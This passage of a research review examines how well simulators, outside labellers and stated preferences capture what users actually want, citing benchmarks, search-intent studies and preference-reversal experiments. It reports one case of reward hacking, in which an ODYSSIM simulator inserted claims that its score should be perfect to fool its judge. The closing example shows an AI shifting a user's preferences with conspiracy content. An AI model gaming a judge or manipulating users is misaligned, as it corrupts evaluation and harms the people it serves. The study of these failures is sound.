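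Zhou and colleagues used every task, so their overall comparison avoids this problem and is better evidence that simulators usually inflate an agent's score on this benchmark. Seshadri and colleagues provide better evidence that the size of the error depends on who the users are. The studies also used different agents, and subtracting a fixed number of points based on either result would not correct a new score. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but they may not simulate users more accurately. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

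### The people were playing a part too

The human customers in both studies had assigned goals. Seshadri and colleagues told theirs, "You want to complete all the requests mentioned in the instructions." Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check, among other things, whether participants had followed their instructions, and kept only the conversations that passed. This check makes sense for comparing people with simulators on the same task, but it tends to remove anyone who departed from the goal. The human score of 92.7 therefore measures how closely role-players resemble one another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer differs from pursuing a real need.

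The measured gap thus concerns how people behave once they have a goal, including how politely they write, how much they reveal and whether they object to mistakes. It doesn't cover how people form or change a goal. In one of Seshadri and colleagues' tasks, a customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160. The simulated customer and the participant were both given an ordered list of fallbacks: ask to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest version, and finally to cancel the whole order. A real customer might have no such list, and might discover what mattered most only when the agent named the item to be cancelled.

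Participants who changed their minds would have lowered the success rate. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged that the user was the main source of failure in 62.2% of those with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. They link the human failures to ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance with the task. Someone who drops a request halfway through is making an error if the request came from an instruction sheet. But a customer with their own order may drop a request because they no longer want the item, and the agent would be right to let them.

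### From synthetic preferences to real ones

Simulated users can also supply training data for systems that adapt to individuals. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to infer a person's tastes from a few choices between pairs of answers, and then write new answers to suit them. They generated 1,500 synthetic users with different ages, locations and genders, and had a language model choose for each one. They later tested the system on 50 people, who chose according to their own tastes.

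The synthetic users' descriptions often did not settle which answer a user would prefer. A user whose description left out food might prefer vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a description left the choice open, Singh and colleagues had a model pick an answer at random and add a detail to the description so that later choices would be consistent with it. The average uncertainty in the choices fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly like going from a 66–34 split between two answers to a 97–3 split. They also discarded comparisons in which the choice changed when they swapped the order of the answers. The method needs consistent data to learn from, but these steps remove almost all indecision from the synthetic users.

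| Who the answers were for | Opponent | How often FSPO's answer won |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 synthetic users | Original model, without personalisation | 82.6% |
| 50 people | Original model, without personalisation | 68.2% |
| 50 people | Model fine-tuned on a variety of answers | 72.3% |

The first two results can reasonably be compared because they have the same opponent. A system with no advantage would win 50% of the time, so a little over half of FSPO's advantage carried over to people. The judging also differed, since a language model decided which answer each synthetic user would prefer. The 72.3% has no matching synthetic result, so it can't be used to measure how much performance changed between synthetic and real users.

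The result with people is encouraging because nobody assigned their tastes, but a person may prefer an answer even when the model has inferred their tastes incorrectly. In the synthetic test, IPO, a standard training method that normally produces one model for everyone, also beat the original model 72.4% of the time. Much of FSPO's advantage may therefore have come from writing answers that most users liked better. Showing participants some answers personalised for somebody else would have helped separate this general improvement from the effect of personalisation.

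### What better simulators have achieved

Several of the researchers who measured the gap between simulated and human customers have since tried to close it. In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions, including chats, forum threads and answers from psychology experiments. They then used reinforcement learning on 23 simulation tasks to produce the simulator OSIM-8B. The table shows its scores on the earlier index.

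| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | OSIM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 46.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Reaction to the agent | 93.5 | 87.6 | 93.2 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 74.5 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 75.4 |

By this measure, OSIM-8B reacted to the agent almost exactly as people did, yet it was much worse than DeepSeek at reproducing the agent's success rate. It would therefore be the less accurate stand-in for testing how well an agent will serve people. The two results can differ because the reaction score counts emotional words, accusations and changes of approach across the whole conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. A score of 93.2 means that simulated customers complain about as often as human ones,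 but they may complain about different things.

Rewarding a model for seeming human can also teach it to exploit the judge. During training on a social task in *ODYSSIM*, a version of the model began to insert claims that its relationship score should be perfect. Adding a penalty cut the detected rate of such tricks from 20–25% to nearly zero. On other tasks, the model learned to give replies such as "I'm fine", which gave the judge little to mark as wrong.

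Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained their simulator to write replies that a judge could not tell apart from a particular person's. They used records of people chatting with AI models and commenting on Reddit, so the original writers had their own reasons for writing. A language model read the person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. It gave a score s from 1, if the real reply seemed much more likely to be the human one, to 7, if the simulated reply did. The reward was:

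r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

With the cap at 5, the simulator gains nothing by seeming much more human than the real person. Wang and colleagues then asked participants to pick out the real reply. Participants chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time in chats and 50% of the time on Reddit. Guessing would give 50%, so they could not identify the real person, and in chats they tended to find the simulator more convincing.

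A reply can pass this test while expressing a different wish from the real user's. Wang and colleagues observe that a reply can sound human without matching what the person said. In one of their examples, the real user changed direction in the middle of a chat, while every simulator stayed with the previous topic. They also tried the simulator on conversations in which users had practical tasks to complete. Its replies scored 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the users had said, but they did not measure whether the simulated users completed the tasks. Their results are good evidence that a simulator can reproduce a person's way of writing, but much weaker evidence that it reproduces what the person is trying to do.

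### Vague and changing goals

A goal can be clear to the user but vague to the agent. In τ-bench, for example, the agent has to ask about anything the customer leaves out. Zhou and colleagues cite the Ambig-SWE benchmark, in which agents work on underspecified software tasks with a simulated user. Tests like this can show whether an agent asks for missing information instead of guessing. But if the simulated user has a complete specification, it can answer every question, so the agent never has to help someone who hasn't decided what they want.

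Researchers could script a change of mind the same way as the fallbacks for the overdrawn card. For example, they could tell a simulated customer to request an exchange, then switch to a refund after hearing the price difference. The expected database would contain the refund, so an agent that carried on with the exchange would fail. This would usefully test whether agents notice the change, but it could not show how often people change their minds at that point, or whether they would do so only because the agent mentioned the refund first.

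The benchmark's designers have good reason to treat an unscripted change in a simulator's goal as a fault, because a final check against the original goal makes no sense if the simulator has lost that goal along the way. Wang and colleagues cite work by Mehri and colleagues, who track a simulated user's goal during the conversation to prevent what they call goal drift. But a simulator losing its goal of buying a particular lamp can produce the same conversation as a user deciding against that lamp. To build a simulator that reproduces such decisions without goal drift, researchers would need records of people changing their own goals and independent evidence of why they did.

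## Intent labels written by someone other than the user

Search engines and AI assistants hold huge records of people pursuing their own aims, but the records seldom include what each person wanted. Researchers usually add third-party labels by having an annotator or a language model describe each user's intent or pick it from a list.

For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators read a single prompt and summarised the writer's underlying intent in one sentence, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. Intents written by a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 to the annotators' summaries. The paper presents this as evidence that the model doesn't reliably recover the user's goal. But the annotators saw only the prompt, so the comparison shows that they and the model read the prompts differently, not which of them understood the users.

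### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually defend third-party labels by showing that independent labellers agree. Labellers can also agree by luck, especially if one label is very common, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the chance level gives 0.

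In an example from the Stanford NLP Group, two judges decide whether 400 documents are relevant to a search. Both say yes to 300 and no to 70, so they agree on 92.5% of the documents. One says yes 80% of the time and the other 77.5%, so they would agree on 66.5% by chance (0.8 × 0.775 + 0.2 × 0.225). Kappa is therefore (0.925 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665), or 0.78.

Kappa between two assessors is calculated only from their labels, so it can be high even when those labels don't match what the searchers intended. Suppose two assessors read 100 queries and both mark as time-sensitive only the ten that mention a date. Their kappa is 1. If the searchers' time-sensitive queries were ten others, each assessor agrees with the searchers on 80 queries. Chance agreement would be 82, so the kappa between each assessor and the searchers is −0.11.

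### Assessors compared with searchers

*Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) measured both kinds of agreement on real searches. *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent* (Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues, 2012) describes how the group obtained the searchers' labels. Eleven colleagues installed a browser plugin that recorded their Google queries. From time to time they looked back over the last 48 hours and filled in a form about what they had hoped to find, labelling 605 queries in total. Four of the paper's authors then filled in the same form as outside assessors, with at least two assessing each query.

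The form covered seven aspects of intent. One aspect, "action type", was whether the searcher wanted to find information, reach a particular website or do something such as buy a ticket. The table gives the average kappa for each aspect.

| Aspect of intent | Between assessors | Between assessor and searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Action type | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Form of the result (text, image, map and so on) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
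| Need for a trustworthy source | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Time sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Location sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Specificity | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Agreement between labellers doesn't establish that their labels are valid. Verberne and colleagues count 0.4 as moderate agreement. The assessors reached that level with one another on four aspects, but with the searchers only on topic and location. On time sensitivity, agreement between assessors was 0.48. Researchers who reported only that figure would have seemed to have a usable answer key, even though the labels agreed poorly with what the searchers said they wanted.

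The assessors probably agreed because they worked from the same few words and made the same reasonable guesses. Of the 90 queries that searchers marked as highly time-sensitive, only two contained a word about time. None of the 33 queries for images contained "image" or "picture". One was "photosynthesis", and most people would expect that searcher to want something to read. A third assessor would probably have chosen text too.

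The study was small, and its participants were all academics who searched mostly about computers and science. The number of queries per person varied so much (an average of 55, with a standard deviation of 73) that a few people may have supplied most of the data. Participants could leave out any query they wanted to keep private, and they may have misremembered a search from two days earlier. The assessors also wrote the paper, so they probably shared a clearer idea of what "specificity" meant than a searcher who had read one line of explanation. Some of the gap between the columns may therefore exist because assessors and searchers interpreted the form differently.

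### Asking searchers straight away

In *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) surveyed searchers about the query they had just typed, using a link on the results pages of T-Online, a German search portal. They compared 549 searchers' answers with labels from two crowd workers. The full set of labels matched for only 11% of queries.

The study also reports agreement on each type of intent, without correcting for chance. The last column below estimates chance agreement from how often searchers and workers used each label. The estimate is a range because the two workers often disagreed. It assumes that agreement that a query was *not* of a given type also counted as a match.

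| Type of intent | Agreement with the searcher | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Local (something nearby) | 85% | 85–90% |
| Transactional (such as a download or game) | 62% | 39–58% |
| Commercial (a possible purchase) | 60% | 52–60% |
| Navigational (a particular website) | 45% | 41–44% |

The 85% agreement on local intent is about what two people would reach by nearly always answering "not local", because fewer than one query in ten was local. Agreement was clearly above chance only for the transactional labels.

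The searchers' own labels had problems too. Some people who typed a web address said they had no particular site in mind. Lewandowski and colleagues checked the answers against the queries and judged only 260 of the 549 answers plausible. They suggest that people misread the questions or, in some cases, didn't yet know what they were looking for. But this check also relies on an outsider's reading of the query. If someone who searched for "Yahoo" didn't label the search navigational, the check counts that label as a mistake, even though the person may have wanted news about the company.

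### Choosing labellers by their agreement with users

A modest number of first-party labels can show which third-party labellers to trust. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) describe how Microsoft does this for its search engine, Bing. Employees, contractors and members of the public mark results of their own searches as good, neutral or bad, at or close to the time of the search. From these marks, the researchers derived about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher rated one result above the other, then tested how well other labellers could predict which one the searcher preferred.

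| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | +24% | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

With only outsiders' labels, Thomas and colleagues would have known that GPT-4 and the crowd workers disagreed, but not which agreed more closely with the searchers. They also point out that collecting more labels from the same workers can't correct a systematic misunderstanding of what searchers want.

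GPT-4 had an easier task than the assessors in the Verberne study because the Bing data described what each searcher needed, so the model had to judge whether a page met a stated need. Thomas and colleagues expect its labels to be less accurate without such descriptions. Its accuracy also depended on how they worded the instructions. On a public test collection, where the people who wrote the search topics had also labelled the documents, kappas ranged from 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 paraphrases of one prompt. It wasn't obvious from the wording which paraphrase would do best, so the researchers needed the first-party labels to find out.

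Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, also found that language models identified writers' emotions better than human outsiders did, though neither did well. They asked 123 people to submit social media posts and mark the emotions each post expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the 729 posts. Agreement with the writer (kappa) ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human labellers did, so a panel of models could easily look more trustworthy than it was. Emotions differ from intents, but a label for either can seem right to other people and wrong to the person it describes.

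### Conversations with AI assistants

A conversation gives a labeller more information than a query, and labellers can agree closely. In *SWE-chat* (2026), two authors sorted 90 real requests to coding agents into seven kinds of intent and agreed on 68, a kappa of 0.71. Two research assistants who classified 1,600 first sessions for *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.84. Labellers agree less on harder judgements. Annotators for *Working with AI* (2025) had to decide which of 20 work activities matched each user's goal, with kappas from 0.41 to 0.58. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two authors judged whether the assistant had completed the user's task and reached a kappa of only 0.25, largely because they disagreed about conversations with no clear task, such as one that opens with "Hi".

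These figures all compare labels written by people other than the user. Even the 0.84 could include misreadings that both research assistants shared. They disagreed mostly about opening messages that were brief, ambiguous or had more than one intent, and settled these cases by discussion or through a third reviewer. This makes scoring possible, but the answer key can end up with only one intent for a user who had two.

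In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a language model sorted conversations by domain of use much better when it also had a summary of the same user's other conversations. The model's kappa with the consensus of two human reviewers was 0.74. The paper suggests that the remaining disagreements reflect genuine ambiguity rather than systematic error, but the model and the reviewers could also share misreadings.

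*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) compared outside judgements of an assistant's output with those of its users. The assistant infers a researcher's profile from papers they choose, then uses it to tailor reports. Twenty-one computer scientists brought their own papers and questions and were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced. Balepur and colleagues then had four language models predict whether users had been satisfied, using the same context and six worked examples. They paired each disliked output with two liked ones, so a judge that always predicted satisfaction would have been right about two-thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that kind of baseline.

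In an earlier test on synthetic users, a language model judged 97% of the best model's profile statements to be consistent with the papers they cited. A statement can be consistent with the cited papers without being true of the researcher. One common complaint from real users was that the tool took something from one or a few papers and presented it as true of their work in general.

These results are compatible with the success at Bing, where the researchers used searchers' labels to choose their prompt and the model judged pages against a described need. Balepur and colleagues used off-the-shelf judges and made the test harder by including liked outputs that resembled the disliked ones. They acknowledge that a judge trained on more data might do better. Training it would still require users' own judgements, which are rare. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a major language-processing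 conference in 2025, only two included studies with real end users.

### Answer keys written by language models

A model can also write the answer key without any user to ask. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PowerLens*, built a system that adjusts 18 phone settings, such as brightness and location accuracy, to save battery while respecting the owner's preferences. They invented five owners, including a student who accepts most power saving and a "power user" who demands a bright, fast screen. GPT-5.4 then wrote each owner's preferred settings for every type of app and battery level. The recovery score was:

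accuracy = Σ wₖ · sₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if setting k matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, with a 10% margin for continuous settings such as brightness. The weight wₖ is larger for settings on which the five owners differ. PowerLens scored 81.7%. It also got a "user experience score" of 4.3 out of 5, which was calculated from agreement with the same key using different weights, not from user ratings.

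Feng and colleagues took sensible precautions against circularity. They told GPT-5.4 to consider only the owner's preferences and not power saving, hid the key from PowerLens, and ran PowerLens on a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. However, two language models may have the same stereotype of what a student wants. Even without its memory of an owner's habits, PowerLens scored 71.4%. Many of those matches may be settings nearly everyone would choose, but the test can't distinguish them from matches caused by assumptions the two models share. A smaller study with ten real owners is better evidence. After two weeks, they gave PowerLens an average satisfaction rating of 4.2 out of 5, although half said they rarely or never noticed its adjustments.

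Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, used invented users to train an assistant that offers help without being asked. They had language models play 1,000 people with backgrounds based on US census data, follow a week of activities and react to the assistant's suggestions. Five people then rated a sample of 600 examples, each containing a persona, an activity and the preference the model had written. Of the 1,000 ratings they gave, 67.4% were "usable", 24.9% "borderline" and 7.7% "unusable". Xuan and colleagues present this as evidence that the preferences are plausible, not that they are realistic for individuals.

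A preference can be plausible without being true, because opposite preferences can both be plausible. A persona who works from home and has a dog might want to hear about deliveries immediately, so that the dog can be shut in another room, or might want all delivery messages held until the evening, so that work isn't interrupted. A rater could reasonably accept either. If the persona were a real person, only that person could say which preference was true, but an invented person has no true preference. Screening for plausibility could also remove true preferences, since real people sometimes want things that nobody would predict.

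Researchers could test whether a model's guesses about people's preferences are true by collecting preferences from real people, mixing each one with the model's guesses about the same person, and asking raters to pick out the real one. If the raters couldn't, the guesses would be plausible but could still be wrong. Xuan and colleagues did test the trained assistant on 34 people, whose reactions are better evidence that it was useful than any rating of the personas.

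### When an outsider's label is good enough

The time users would need to label their own intent is a serious argument for third-party labels, though researchers can overstate it. Feng and colleagues estimate that real people would need about 180 hours per profile to specify their preferred settings. Their own figures give 36 hours, because each profile has 144 scenarios that take 15 minutes each. The 180 hours would cover all five profiles.

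Privacy is another good reason to have someone other than the user write the labels. Asking users to label their own intent often requires them to hand over their searches or messages, and those who refuse may want different things from those who agree. Xuan and colleagues could train their assistant without collecting any real user's logs.

Sometimes the intent is also plain from the words. A customer who writes "cancel my order" almost certainly wants to cancel it, and in the Verberne study, outsiders' labels agreed moderately with searchers' own on topic and location. But a place name was an unreliable clue, since searchers marked only 36 of the 72 queries that named a place as highly dependent on location. For some tasks, researchers want to measure the outsider's reaction itself, as when they ask whether a comment would strike readers as toxic.

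Intent is harder to label for safety classifiers. The annotators for *Paved with True Intents* disagreed with an existing dataset's harm labels on 28% of prompts, mostly adversarial ones. People who write such prompts often have a reason to disguise what they want, so the wording is least reliable as evidence of intent for the prompts where the label matters most.

Researchers who only want to know how common an intent is can tolerate some wrong labels if the errors cancel out, which doesn't always happen. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared a model's labels with the researchers' own on 194 conversations from four countries. The model found 78% of the conversations the researchers had labelled "Expressing", but the researchers agreed with only 35% of the model's "Expressing" labels. At those rates, the model would apply the label about 2.2 times as often as the researchers (0.78 / 0.35),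 so the paper treats its estimate as an upper bound.

Verberne and colleagues recommend using searchers' own labels as test data where possible. If that is too expensive for a whole dataset, researchers could ask a few hundred users what they wanted and report how well outsiders' labels match the users' answers for each kind of request. Outsiders could then label the remaining requests of the kinds where the match was good. A poor match would need more investigation, because the outsiders may have misread the users, or the users may not have decided what they wanted.

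## Experiments on whether people hold stable preferences to recover

Asking users what they wanted gives reliable ground truth only if they wanted something definite before anyone asked. Many psychologists think people often form a preference only while answering, based on whatever the question draws their attention to. They call this a constructed preference, and a different question about the same options can produce a different one.

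### Two bets and two ways of asking

The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked people about pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff, such as these:

| Bet | If you win | If you lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
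| Riskier | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If both answers reflected the same stable value for each bet, students would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Instead, 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 83% of students never made it.

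Lichtenstein and Slovic think people treat the same information differently when pricing a bet than when choosing between two. Someone naming a price starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards, usually by too little. This hardly affects the price of a near-certain $4 but greatly inflates the price of a one-in-three chance of $16. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

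The reversals also happened when 14 students played for real money and answered each question three times. In an interview transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safer bet all three times but priced it at 400 points and the riskier bet at 550. Lichtenstein explained that she could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 401. He would lose 149 points, and she could repeat the trade indefinitely. He saw the problem but still preferred the safer bet, and he felt that pricing the riskier one below 400 would be dishonest. Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this trade, and two refused to change anything.

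Careless answers could produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether they could explain the whole pattern. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet in a proportion p of cases, and that they slip at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Then:

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

Here a is the share of cases in which both answers favour the safer bet, and d is the share in which both favour the riskier one. The share in which the person chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher is b, and the share with the opposite reversal is c. In the first experiment, a was 8.5%, b 42.5%, c 3.1% and d 45.9%, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. This rules out slips at the same fixed rates for everyone, but people might slip more often when two bets seem almost equally good.

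### What a better model of noise changes

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that people's choices and the prices they state can differ even if their preferences are perfectly stable. For example, suppose a lottery is always worth $20 to someone, and a researcher compares it with a sure $18. The person's stated value for the lottery varies around $20 with a standard deviation of $2. Their choices are noisier, as if the value varied with a standard deviation of $8. They will state a value below $18 only 16% of the time but will take the sure $18 40% of the time, so they seem more cautious when choosing.

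O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore work out which pairs of results stable preferences allow. If a person's noise is as likely to push an answer up as down, that person should favour the same option more than half the time under both methods. The same is true of a group if its preferences are spread symmetrically around the average and are unrelated to the noise. Under these assumptions, an experiment counts against stable preferences only if most people favour the safer option under one method and most favour the riskier option under the other, by more than chance would explain.

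They applied this test to 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 experiments in which the same people gave both choices and valuations.

| Result | 323 earlier experiments | 424 experiments on the same people |
|---|---|---|
| People favoured the safer option more often when choosing | 72% | 80% |
| The two shares differed significantly (the traditional test) | 67% | 55% |
| The two shares fell on opposite sides of 50% | 45% | 23% |
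| They did so by more than chance would explain | 20% | 12% |

On the last row's test, 80–90% of the experiments are consistent with stable preferences. This result seriously weakens the usual argument that any gap between choices and prices proves that people construct their preferences. It is much weaker evidence that preferences are stable, because two shares picked at random would fall on the same side of 50% half the time.

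The 1971 data show how lenient the test is. Over the six pairs of bets, students favoured the safer bet in 51.0% of choices but only 11.6% of price comparisons. The gap is nearly 40 percentage points, yet the test would not reject stable preferences because 51.0% is too close to an even split. The test allows for the possibility that the students mildly preferred the riskier bets and chose almost at random. That possibility is hard to reconcile with the students' own ratings of how strong each preference was. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), the average was about 3, and it was no lower for choices they later reversed.

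O'Donoghue and colleagues then used the link between each person's choices and valuations, looking at people whose stated value was about equal to the amount on offer. A stated value is partly noise, so a person's true value is probably closer to the group's average than their stated value is. If the offer is below that average, these people should choose the safer option less than half the time, but they chose it 55% of the time.

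In a stronger test, O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise are both normally distributed, and compared the average preferences implied by choices and by valuations. The averages differed significantly in 77% or 82% of 84 groups of experiments, depending on the estimation method. When people chose between a sure amount and a lottery, they were more cautious than in their valuations if the lottery had two outcomes, but less cautious if it had three. Adding a standard correction to one method therefore can't fix the problem. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the differences could instead come from wrong assumptions about noise, and the valuations were visibly lopsided.

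These data also contain good evidence that people don't invent their preferences from nothing. They seem to bring a preference with them, which the question then shifts. In the middle half of the groups, the estimated correlation between a person's preferences under the two methods was at least 0.31 to 0.42. So someone who is cautious when choosing also tends to be cautious when naming a value.

### Failing to notice a swapped answer

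Developers often train AI assistants on people's choices between two pieces of text. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well people keep track of such choices. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. After half of these choices, a new page showed a response and asked them to explain why they had picked it. Four of these ten pages showed the response the participant had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants detected 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

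Wu used language models to sort the explanations by which response they described, and then checked the results by hand.

| Explanation after a swap | Share |
|---|---|
| Pointed out that this was not the response they chose | 9.0% |
| Described the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the response that had replaced it | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

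Failing to object to a swap is weak evidence that someone had no preference. They may have forgotten the exact text, trusted the website or decided not to complain. The participants who praised features found only in their original choice evidently remembered something about why they chose it. Nine others never objected during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

Some explanations fitted the replacement, which is more troubling for anyone who asks users to confirm their intent. One participant had chosen an account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but praised the "specific and accurate information" in a replacement that described Lucifer as a planet. People can apparently give sincere reasons for a choice they never made, so a plausible explanation doesn't confirm that a label is correct.

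The 91% also does not estimate how many labels are wrong, because the swaps happened after participants had chosen and their original clicks still recorded what they had picked. Showing them the same pairs again on another day would have better tested whether their preferences were stable, and Wu lists this as future work. Wu also cites experiments by Johansson and colleagues in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced which faces they chose later. This is stronger evidence that preferences are constructed, since people came to prefer a face partly because they believed they had already chosen it.

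### Why accuracy can hide bad labels

Wu also asked whether developers would notice if many of their labels were wrong. Wu reversed some labels at random in a set of 160,800 human comparisons, trained reward models on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels. The table shows the results for the smaller of two types of model.

| Training labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
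|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Accuracy stays high because it depends only on which response the model scores higher. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. If someone reverses 30% of the labels at random, 62% of the labels still favour A (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). A model trained on these labels will still score A higher, but A's lead in the labels has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 24. In Wu's smaller model, the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed. In the larger model, it halved at about 33%.

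A recovery score based on accuracy can therefore look good even if many of the answers behind it were arbitrary. The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing labels for the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the difference in scores largely intact, but reversing them for the 30% closest to a tie nearly eliminated it. People are also least likely to have a firm preference in close pairs.

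### Telling a preference from an answer

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort people's ratings of AI responses into four kinds. The scores in the table come from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and each row shows one person's scores for the same response on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | What the person rated | Scores out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
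| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement based on whatever stood out at the time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | A misunderstanding or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 |
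| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people | 63, 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests to distinguish genuine preferences from non-attitudes, constructed preferences and careless answers. Researchers can ask the same question again later, and very different answers suggest a non-attitude. They can reword the question without changing its meaning, and a different answer suggests a constructed preference. They can also reverse the order of the options to catch careless answers, or compare answers to related questions to see whether the person has a coherent view. Genuine preferences should generally pass these tests.

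If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "kind", both will pass these tests of consistency while rating different things. Both sets of ratings are reliable, but at least one may not validly measure what the researcher meant. Interviewing people about how they understood the question would help to detect this.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored identical responses at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common each kind is among ratings in general. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement about whether a response gave anyone a reason to care. A user who gave a greeting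 10 out of 100, for example, might have been fed up with the chatbot by then.

The researchers applied the rewording test to PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to another version of the same request. But across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 70.8% of people's ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 16.7% differed by more than 30.

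Inconsistent raters could also change what the majority appears to think. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering them out flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew groups of five raters from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half, and compared their majority verdicts with those of groups drawn from all raters. Verdicts flipped for 17 requests with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the first count is about 11% and the two together are about 18.7%. The published percentage may therefore combine both comparisons.

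Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. Someone who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous could count as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings next week.

Whatever the measure captures, it is related to how strict people are. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. Researchers who drop erratic raters to clean up an answer key could therefore unintentionally make it stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering improves reward models.

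### When the preference itself changes

People can also have a clear preference and later replace it with another. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) represent this by letting the reward function change over time. They write the person's state of mind at time t as θₜ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same event can then have a different reward depending on which state of mind is used to evaluate it.

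In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob would at first give this a reward of −100, but seeing such content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who would give it +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories three days in a row. Bob judges the first day's content with his original preferences and the rest with his new ones.

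| Whose preference counts | Formula | Total over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | Σ R(θ₀) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's on each day | Σ R(θₜ) | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's at the end | Σ R(θ_final) | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

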